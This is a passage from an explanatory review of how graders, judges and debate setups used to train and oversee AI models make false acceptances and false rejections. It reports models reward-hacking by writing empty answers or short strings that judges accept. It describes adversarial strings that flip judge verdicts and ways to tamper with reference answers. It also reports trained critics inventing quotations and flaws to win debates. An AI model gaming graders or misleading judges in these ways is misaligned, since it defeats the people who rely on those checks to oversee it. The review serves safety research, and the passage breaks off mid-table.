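In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) argues that false acceptances are more directly connected than false rejections to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. If a model happens to write a wrong answer that the grader accepts, training makes that answer more common, so it earns more rewards and becomes more common still. A false rejection doesn't reinforce itself this way, and the model may even escape it by finding another form of the answer that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention a model that began answering in Chinese because its grader rejected correct answers in English.

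In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the grader accepted. Other graders they tested had the same weakness. GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer in up to 35 percent of cases.

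Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, compared graders over ten training runs each on mathematics problems. Five runs with an ordinary grader collapsed, and the grader accepted many wrong answers. Empty answers made up 88 percent of the false acceptances across these runs and a second set on GSM8K. None of the ten runs with a grader hardened against such tricks collapsed, and the share of correct answers rose from 15.4 to 19.0 percent.

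A grader can have serious flaws that a model never exploits during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produced each kind of worthless answer by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. It exploited flaws only on hard problems, where an accepted worthless answer was often the only rewarded answer in its group. Lyu and colleagues had first planted the worthless answers in the model's earlier training data. When they didn't, the model wrote such answers so rarely that it exploited no flaws in 300 training steps.

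### Evidence that false rejections can cost more

Most of the argument above concerns false acceptances that follow a pattern, which a model can learn to reproduce. When researchers add errors at random, false acceptances and false rejections have much more similar effects. *Checking the Checkers* reports a programming experiment by Rad and colleagues in which the gap was 0.3 in both conditions. The model reached 16.0 percent accuracy when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 percent when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 percent under perfect grading.

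*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found the opposite on GSM8K, where two small Qwen models lost accuracy faster when false rejections increased than when false acceptances did. Having the models write more answers per question did not close the gap with accurate grading.

The difficulty of the problems may explain the disagreement. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the strength of the signal is the gap divided by that number:

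signal = (1 − a − r) / √(q(1 − q)), where q = a + (1 − a − r)p

A grader that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and one that rejects 20 percent of correct answers both have a gap of 0.8. On problems that the model solves 20 percent of the time, the signal is 1.7 for the first grader and 2.2 for the second, so false acceptances do more harm. On problems that it solves 80 percent of the time, the signal is 2.2 for the first and 1.7 for the second, so false rejections do more harm. The programming model was close to the first case, with only about a fifth of its answers right, while small models on GSM8K are closer to the second, since they can reach 65 to 75 percent.

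Rad and colleagues' analysis also implies that false rejections slow the late stage of training. Taking ten times as many training steps eventually cuts the share of wrong answers about a hundredfold if there are no false rejections, but only tenfold if they occur at any constant rate. At that stage nearly every answer is correct, and the zero scores randomly given to some correct answers make it hard to identify the few wrong ones.

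El Mansouri and colleagues provide a less controlled comparison, because they trained models with actual reward models instead of artificial errors. The Llama-based reward model has a gap of 0.460 and AceMath has a gap of 0.588, so AceMath should have produced the better models, but it produced worse ones every time.

| Model and training method | Accuracy with the Llama-based grader | Accuracy with AceMath |
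|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GRPO without the division | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO without the division | 64.0% | 52.5% |

AceMath's many false rejections are an obvious possible cause. Its error rates may also have been higher on the models' own answers than on the altered solutions used to measure those rates. El Mansouri and colleagues then adjusted the rewards to compensate for the measured error rates. This raised the last AceMath result to 59.2 percent, still below the other grader's unadjusted result.

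Results from Qwen models need particular caution. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards, which have a gap of zero, raised a Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards did little for other model families or made them worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the field may underestimate the harm from both kinds of error.

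The evidence indicates that false acceptances are the most destructive errors when a model can learn to trigger them, since they can wipe out its ability to do the task. In one controlled test, a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When errors occur at random, neither false acceptances nor false rejections are consistently worse.

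### Choosing which correct answers fail

The gap formula assumes that a grader's errors are independent of an answer's features, so every correct answer has the same chance of rejection. An attacker who chose which correct answers to reject would break this assumption. If an attacker made AceMath reject every correct answer on one subject that accounts for 1 percent of the training questions, its overall false rejection rate would rise only from 39.2 to 39.8 percent, and its average gap would fall from 0.588 to 0.582. But the gap on that subject would be 1 − 0.02 − 1 = −0.02. Wrong answers there would receive slightly more reward on average than correct ones, and training would slowly teach the model to get the subject wrong.

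Changing its answer format would not help the model here, although it helped the model that switched to Chinese. The closest experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this, because the model's progress stalled when false rejections covered a whole domain.

An attacker would find it easier to tamper with the reference answers and tests than with the model's answers, which the model writes itself during training. A wrong reference makes a grader reject the correct answer and accept a wrong one that matches the reference. When researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own mistakes, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 percent of the references wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong, but these drops reflect both false rejections and false acceptances. A correct reference in an unusual form, such as 12/36 for 1/3, might cause only false rejections, and a person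 who checked it would find no mistake. None of these studies tested references like that.

Attacks on graders almost always aim for false acceptance. *AdvJudge-Zero* calculates a score for each verdict:

F = (model's score for "No") − (model's score for "Yes")

The grader rejects the answer if F is positive and accepts it if F is negative. The attack starts with a wrong answer that the grader rejects, then searches for short strings of likely text that make F negative. When such strings replaced the whole answer, at least one string in the collection worked on more than 90 percent of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of grader and dataset. When Li and colleagues added the strings to an ordinary wrong answer, the rate was 58 percent for the most vulnerable grader and at most 23 percent for graders based on Qwen or Gemma.

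The reverse attack would start with a correct answer that the grader accepts and search for strings that make F positive. It would need few new techniques, but Li and colleagues studied only flips from "No" to "Yes", and Zhao and colleagues looked only for wrongly accepted answers. Ray's tests of mathematics graders can reveal false rejections because they include correct answers. His main tests of programming graders and of graders for tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, use only incorrect answers.

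Attacks that deliberately make graders reject correct answers are therefore largely untested. The closest test is the audit of equivalent rewrites, in which the least tolerant configuration rejected 46 percent of the rewrites. An attacker who searched for the rewrite of each answer most likely to be rejected would presumably cause more rejections. These rewrites change only an answer's formatting, unlike the persuasive arguments that can turn a debate judge against a correct answer.

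Defences against false acceptance can also make a grader reject correct answers. Li and colleagues hardened one grader by training it to reject examples built from a few of their strings. It accepted only 83.5 percent of correct answers when they used five strings, but all of them when they used ten. Zhao and colleagues considered the same risk after adding 20,000 worthless answers, all marked wrong, to their grader's training data. The grader still agreed closely with human markers, but that measure counts false acceptances and false rejections together.

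## Arguing a judge out of a correct verdict

Some verifiers receive arguments before they decide. In AI debate, a proposed method for supervising advanced AI systems, one system defends an answer and another argues against it in front of a judge. An attacker can persuade the judge to reject a correct answer.

### How debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for questions too hard for a person to answer or even check. Two AI systems each state an answer and take turns making short statements, and a judge then picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The judge in the original proposal is a human, but many later experiments use an AI model weaker than the debaters.

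Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last disputed point, not compare everything about the two places.

Suppose Alice makes one statement x about a question q, Bob makes one reply y, and H(q, x, y) is 1 if the judge then sides with Alice. Alice can be sure of winning if

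∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is a statement x that holds up against every possible reply y. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play and enough turns, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take an enormous amount of time.

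Real debaters don't play perfectly, so the proposal depends on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### Completeness and soundness

A debate method is complete if a debater can successfully defend true claims, and sound if an honest opponent can defeat false ones. An opponent who defeats a true claim attacks completeness and causes a false rejection, whereas a debater who wins with a false claim attacks soundness and causes a false acceptance.

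In a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, a judge who rejects the right answer also accepts the wrong one. If the judge chooses correctly in 80 percent of debates, the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate are therefore both 20 percent.

In a debate over a single claim, one system defends the claim, a critic may attack it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection can be very different. For example, a judge who rejects every claim never accepts a false one but is wrong about every true one.

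### Long arguments that nobody can check

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build long arguments that contained a fatal error but gave no clue to where it was. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example is RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors would take an impractical amount of computing to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false but can't say which without finding a factor. The same problem arises if the dishonest debater splits each claim again.

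The same tactic works against a true claim. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors and presents a proof that a standard test for such numbers is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that the proof must have a mistake somewhere but that nobody can tell where. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other doesn't. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because the two arguments look so different. They could not find such a difference in their physics debates.

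Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and the judge has time to check 10. If one step is wrong, the judge has a 1 percent chance of finding it. If sound and flawed arguments are equally common, finding no error in 10 steps raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50 percent to only 50.3 percent. Accepting every argument that passes this check would let through nearly all the flawed ones, but rejecting them all would also reject every sound one.

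A critic can argue a judge out of a correct verdict without identifying a flaw. If the critic persuades the judge that each step of an argument with about 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the whole argument appears to have only a 37 percent chance of being right. To resist, the judge would have to be almost certain of each step. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one set of physics arguments in which the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident about a step to favour the honest side. They considered this unreasonable to expect.

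If the judge checked every step, there would be little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to check or that still hold despite a few errors.

### Betting on the opponent's doubts

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a method that doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, makes an argument. The other, the estimator, only says how likely its parts are to be true. The debate has these steps:

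1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover wins the bet if these new probabilities imply a different probability for the original claim, in the direction the prover predicted.
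5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it.
6. In the last round, human judgement settles a claim small enough to check directly.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, and both sides know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and still assign the original claim a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim that turns out to be true, the estimate was off by only 10 points, so the prover gains little.

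Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for each side. If the argument has d levels of subclaims, then

honest prover's expected payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)

and, for any prover facing a suitable estimator,

average payoff ≤ (share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The first guarantee, completeness, holds against any estimator, however powerful. The second is soundness. The estimator can shrink the margin of error, η, by doing more computation.

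Completeness assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε chance of changing. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A conclusion that depends on every one of 300 subclaims has a ρ of 300, because an estimator could assign each subclaim a 1 in 300 chance of being false and also assign a probability of 1 to one of them being false.

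Soundness requires neither assumption. If the prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the method rejects it because it can't distinguish such a claim from a false one. The method reduces false acceptances partly by allowing these false rejections, a choice Brown-Cohen and colleagues made deliberately and describe as erring "on the side of safety".

Raising ρ would admit more fragile arguments but require much more computation. An argument of 1,024 essential steps, split in half ten times, is stable with a ρ of 2, but that ρ guarantees the honest prover a payoff of only 1/2,048. The margin η has to be smaller than that payoff. The estimator's computation grows with 1/η², which would be more than 4 million, so checking all 1,024 steps would take less computation.

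Three of the co-authors later found and corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The result is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often trained debaters would defeat true claims.

### Debates between two answers

In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Later studies in which the judge could see the same information found smaller benefits or none.

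Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The table shows how often they rejected the true one.

| Judge | True statement rejected before | True statement rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | 42.4% |
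| GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.7% | 52.5% |

The human judges started below chance partly because Carro and colleagues made sure about half of them held a false belief about the topic. Debate helped the humans and GPT-5.2, but Gemma ended up rejecting true statements about as often as if it were guessing. The change for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

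In another test, Carro and colleagues instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judges, to hold a correct general belief about each topic. After a debate, the judges' accuracy rose slightly, from 91 to 93 percent. After a conversation with a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the other half, it fell from 92 to 75 percent. An attacker therefore has a better chance when nobody defends the true claim, as is usual in automated fact-checking, where the person who made the claim doesn't take part.

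Adding more judges doesn't necessarily protect a correct verdict. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5 percent of cases and switched to a correct answer in only 8.6 percent. In panels that mixed different models, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Copies of one model probably share blind spots, so a false argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the others.

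Human judges also respond to more than the truth of an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided in 121 of 196 cases with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias. Of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies, only two did so. A debater could use the same technique to defend or defeat a true answer, so these figures measure persuasion, not false rejections.

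### Correct answers abandoned after criticism

A simpler experiment removes the second debater. A model answers a question correctly, reads an argument for a wrong answer and then answers again. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on seven models in *Who Flips?*, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions. They had models write the false arguments and presented them without any sign that a person disagreed.

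The models abandoned between 17.5 percent (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3 percent (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent. On average, one-sentence arguments worked about as well as ten-sentence ones. Telling a model that the argument was its own raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. Choosing the most effective of different models' arguments for each question raised the rate by up to 24 points, and an attacker could do the same.

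All seven models ran with their reasoning modes turned off, which may have made them easier to mislead. Some answers might also have changed without any argument. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 changed 4 of 20 correct answers when asked only whether it was sure.

To isolate the effect of a user challenging a model's answer, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran each conversation with and without the challenge, for about 760,000 runs in total across eleven leading models. Models that held firm when a user merely questioned their answer did not necessarily hold firm when the user asserted the opposite, and vice versa. When the models had to answer yes or no, pressure also made them more likely to say "no". A judge asked whether a solution is correct could therefore become more likely to reject it under pressure, even if the criticism is wrong.

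A model that changes its answer after criticism may also be correcting a mistake. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the two models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 42 and 43 percent of cases when users pushed back, but from a wrong answer to the right one in only 12.5 and 14 percent. A follow-up with eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow and disappears at 7 to 8 billion parameters.

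Criticism can do more harm than good even when a judge is equally likely to abandon a correct verdict and a wrong one. If the judge is right about 80 of 100 claims and changes 20 percent of its verdicts in each group, criticism overturns 16 correct verdicts and corrects only 4 wrong ones.

The follow-up also shows why abstentions, where the model gives up its answer without choosing another, need a separate count. For one small Qwen model, emotional pushback caused fewer switches to a wrong answer than simple pushback did. With abstentions included, emotional pushback appeared more harmful, although this second difference could be due to chance.

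Training a judge to resist all criticism would prevent these losses, but it would defeat the purpose of a debate. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training a model not to yield without new evidence can make it worse at correcting its mistakes when evidence does arrive.

### Critics that report flaws that don't exist

Among studies of debates over a single answer, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates the two errors most clearly. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table gives approximate error rates, calculated from the paper's counts, for judges who saw only the answer and judges who read a full debate.

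| Solver and judge | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, debate | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 17% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 35% | 1% | 40% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 6% | 5% | 65% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 5% | 5% | 40% | 42% |
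| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 21% | 12% | 32% | 43% |

Debate did not increase false rejections for any pair, and on the puzzles it almost eliminated them. A judge working alone sometimes derived the wrong rule for a puzzle and rejected the right solution. The critic usually agreed with correct solutions, which helped the judge avoid that mistake. The results show that an honest critic can protect correct answers. But these critics were free to agree and had not been trained to win, so the results don't show that judges can withstand a hostile critic.

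Even without a reason to lie, the critics objected to between 1 and 16 percent of correct answers, depending on the model. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the correct solution, misread a 6 in the solver's identical answer as a 7 and called it an error. The solver quoted the answer again, but the critic repeated the charge. In a programming problem, a critic traced the code by hand, skipped a line that reduced a counter, and then reported a wrong output. It repeated the trace after the solver pointed out the missing line.

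A judge can catch such errors by doing its own check of the objection. In reviews of correct verdicts, the judges in the first three pairs did their own checking in at least 91 percent of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 31 percent, compared with 82 percent when only the solver argued. It tended to summarise the critic's argument instead, which would make it easier to mislead with invented flaws.

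But instructions to check can also lead a judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues describe a judge that overruled both debaters and rejected a correct program because of a bug it had invented. The judge wrote that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented this. The researchers suspect that an instruction to construct an independent counterexample encouraged the judge to make one up.

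Similar errors occur outside debates. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for open mathematical problems that includes a critic. The critic rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. It also accepted an incorrect solution to another problem. In *ACT as Human* (2025), models that checked the labels in image and text datasets wrongly flagged roughly 5 to 15 percent of each dataset's labels as errors.

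### Critics trained to win

Training can lead a critic to attack correct solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r, so the critic gained by persuading the judge to reject a solution, whether or not it was correct.

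In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured long texts. The solver began training with an accuracy of roughly 65 percent. If its accuracy was still at that level and the critic won 95 percent of debates, at least 92 percent of the correct solutions lost:

(95 − 35) / 65 ≈ 0.92

Of the solutions, 35 percent were wrong, and the critic was right to defeat those. These runs are probably the strongest evidence that a trained opponent can argue a judge out of correct verdicts on a large scale, although Kenton and colleagues describe them only briefly.

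Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the critic from dominating. With the limit, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent with rewards based on the true answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to trick the judge into accepting wrong solutions, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was one.

The critic still learned to object to almost everything. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solver or falsely accused it of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable.

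Kenton and colleagues score the judge with one number that combines false rejections and false acceptances, so their results don't show how many correct solutions the critic got the judge to reject under the word limit. When they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the judge made more mistakes, but the solver's accuracy still rose about as much as before. This fits the earlier analysis of graders, in which training still works as long as correct answers earn more on average than wrong ones. The result is less reassuring when a judge decides individual cases, because later training can't make up for rejecting a correct answer.

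## How unequal error costs help the attacker

A judge that decides individual cases needs a rule for how much doubt justifies a rejection. If a false acceptance would do much more harm than a false rejection, it makes sense to reject on slight suspicion. An attacker who wants a true claim rejected then has to create only slight suspicion.

### The threshold for rejecting an item

Let q be the probability that an item is bad, meaning false, wrong, forged or harmful. Let R be the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false acceptance, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting the item has an expected cost of qA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − q)R. Rejecting is cheaper when

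(1 − q)R < qA

which rearranges to

q > R / (R + A)

The threshold for rejecting a claim is a 50 percent probability that it is false if the two errors cost the same, and a 1 percent probability if a false acceptance costs 99 times as much as a false rejection. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule and notes that it can be rational to treat an item as bad when it is probably good. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

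Suppose a verifier gives an honest item a 0.5 percent chance of being bad, which is odds of 1 to 199. If the verifier rejects items above a 1 percent threshold, an attacker needs evidence that roughly doubles those odds. With a 50 percent threshold, the evidence would have to multiply them by 199. The low threshold also makes false acceptances harder to cause, because an attacker with a bad item scored at 50 percent would have to cut its odds of being bad by a factor of 99.

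In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) tested how attacks affect image classifiers that weigh some errors more heavily than others. They designated 100 of 1,000 kinds of object as sensitive. They set the cost of mistaking a sensitive object for an ordinary one at 200 units, and the cost of the reverse mistake at 5. They altered pictures slightly to push the classifier towards random wrong labels. The attack cut accuracy from 68 to 57 percent when the classifier chose the most likely label, and from 61 to 41 percent when it chose the label with the lowest expected cost.

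The cautious classifier therefore lost almost twice as much accuracy, but its average cost under attack was 2.9 units, compared with 8.4 for the other classifier. The accuracy figures pool every kind of mistake, so they don't show how many ordinary objects the cautious classifier labelled as sensitive. That mistake corresponds to a false rejection. The cautious classifier tolerates a higher risk of it because it costs only a fortieth as much as the reverse mistake.

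### Costs, calibration and appeals

The argument that caution makes it easy for an attacker to cause false rejections assumes that the operator sets the error costs in advance, that the verifier's probabilities are accurate, and that nobody can appeal.

In practice, the costs can differ from item to item. In Elkan's card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the whole amount, while a legitimate payment earns it 2 percent. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and refusing a fraudulent one brings a benefit of $20 because it may prevent further fraud. These figures imply that the bank should refuse when

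q > (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The rejection threshold is 34 percent for a $20 payment, 15 percent for $100 and 3.8 percent for $1,000. An attacker could therefore get a legitimate item rejected by making it look more damaging if it were bad, even if it looks no more likely to be bad.

An operator who notices an attack can raise R. Doubling it moves a 1 percent threshold to about 2 percent, which makes little difference to an attacker with strong evidence. Operators may also set R too low initially, because false rejections often harm someone else. If R is zero, the rule rejects every item that has any chance of being bad.

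The probabilities matter more. A verifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 1 percent of the items it scores at 1 percent are bad. A verifier can lose its calibration when the base rate in use differs from the one in its training data. Elkan proved how to correct for this if nothing else has changed. In terms of odds, the correction is

correct odds = verifier's odds × (odds of a bad item in use) / (odds of a bad item in training)

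Suppose half the training items were bad, but only 1 percent of incoming items are. An item that the verifier scores at 50 percent then has a 1 percent chance of being bad. An operator who rejected everything scored above 1 percent, without correcting the scores for this difference, would reject items with as little as a 1 in 9,800 chance of being bad.

A 1 percent threshold also requires unusually precise scores. Hartnett and colleagues found that their classifier's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 5.5 percentage points, or 1.6 points after calibration. Even the smaller gap exceeds 1 point, although they measured it on the classifier's confidence in its preferred label, and it could be smaller for very low probabilities. Calibration can also get worse when the answers come from a different model. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that rejected 68 percent of wrong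 answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

Irrelevant changes in presentation can also affect a verifier's verdicts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The evidence stayed the same, while the accompanying account of how an assistant had chosen the restaurant ranged from none to detailed. As the account became more detailed, one model's false rejection rate rose from 58 to 96 percent. The additional rejections caught almost no more wrong recommendations, since the share caught across all five models rose only from 99.3 to 100 percent.

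Two Claude models barely changed their verdicts. For the other models, labelling each review with the restaurant it described sharply reduced false rejections but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack, but their results suggest that someone who could pad the explanation attached to a rival's work might get the work rejected without altering the work itself.

A verifier could account for attacks by giving suspicious evidence less weight. Suppose published denials exist for 50 percent of false claims and 1 percent of true ones. A denial is then 50 times as likely if the claim is false. If attackers plant denials against another 10 percent of true claims, that ratio falls to about 4.5. After finding a denial, a verifier perfectly calibrated to these rates would raise an honest claim's chance of being false from 0.5 percent to 2.2 percent. That is still above the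 1 percent threshold, so the verifier would reject the claim.

Appeals reduce the harm of each false rejection, but they also lower the threshold. Suppose appeals reverse 80 percent of false rejections and the delay does harm equal to a tenth of R in every case. The average harm of a false rejection falls to 0.3R, and the threshold falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent. An operator following the rule would reject more honest items at first, because appeals would reverse most of those rejections. Appeals help only if people know that the verifier rejected their item and have time to appeal.

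### When most rejections are wrong

A verifier with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the items it rejects. Suppose 1 percent of the 10,000 items it receives are bad. It catches 95 percent of the bad items and falsely rejects 2 percent of the good ones. An attack then raises the false rejection rate to 10 percent.

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items rejected | 95 | 95 |
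| Good items rejected | 198 | 990 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 32% | 9% |
| Bad items accepted | 5 | 5 |
| Total cost if A = 99R | 693R | 1,485R |

In the example, there are 99 good items for every bad one, so a small error rate on the good items produces more rejections than a high detection rate on the bad ones. Axelsson argues in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that this makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection systems. The verifier would need a false rejection rate below 0.96 percent for even half of its rejections to be correct.

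The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

The last row of the table shows why an operator might do nothing about the attack. Accepting every item would cost 9,900R, so the verifier is still worth using at 1,485R. The false rejection rate would have to reach 95 percent before the operator did equally well without a verifier. This comparison omits harm to the people whose items are rejected unless the operator's estimate of R includes it.

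Reviewing the rejections is a more immediate burden. At five minutes each, the 293 rejections before the attack take about 24 hours to review, and the 1,085 during the attack take about 90 hours.

### Adding more checks

Cautious operators often require an item to pass several checks in a row, and each one adds false rejections. If each of five independent checks falsely rejects 2 percent of good items, the share that fail at least one is

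1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 percent

Even without an attacker, that rate is nearly as high as the one the attack produced in the example. An attacker also has more chances to succeed, because only one check has to reject the item. An attack that works on each check 30 percent of the time would work on at least one of the five checks 83 percent of the time.

A majority vote does much better if the checks are independent. Three of the five would have to reject a good item, which would happen by chance to about 1 item in 13,000. The attack that works 30 percent of the time on each check would succeed against the majority vote only 16 percent of the time.

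Language models are far from independent, however, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers estimate how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth with the formula

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. The n judges count as n votes when ρ is 0 and as one vote when ρ is 1.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

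The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent judges.

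Some of the shared mistakes resembled false rejections. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of those errors were incorrect "contradiction" verdicts. In 12 cases, most human annotators thought the sentence followed, so the panel's verdict was like refuting a supported claim. But many of the 51 items had divided the annotators, so some of the judges' answers may be defensible.

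Using stronger models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models were 91 to 93 percent accurate, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.83 independent votes but was slightly less accurate than the panel of three, at 91.5 percent compared with 93.3 percent, so a panel worth fewer independent votes can still be more accurate.

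Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes but outperformed every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

None of these three studies involved an attacker, and their correlations combine errors in both directions. Shared errors on ordinary items suggest that an attack on one judge may also work on others, but this varies. For example, the text that made Llama Guard 3 block harmless requests also worked well on Llama Guard 2 but hardly ever worked on GPT-4o. An operator would have to attack the whole panel to find out how much protection voting provides.

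### What happens to a flagged item

The effect of an attack also depends on what the operator does with the items a verifier flags. The table applies five policies to the 10,000 items in the earlier example. It assumes that reviewers can check 300 flagged items, chosen at random if more are flagged, that they never make a mistake, and that nobody wins an appeal for a bad item.

| Policy for flagged items | Good items rejected, no attack | Good items rejected, attack | Bad items accepted, no attack | Bad items accepted, attack |
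|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let all pass | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Block all | 198 | 990 | 5 | 5 |
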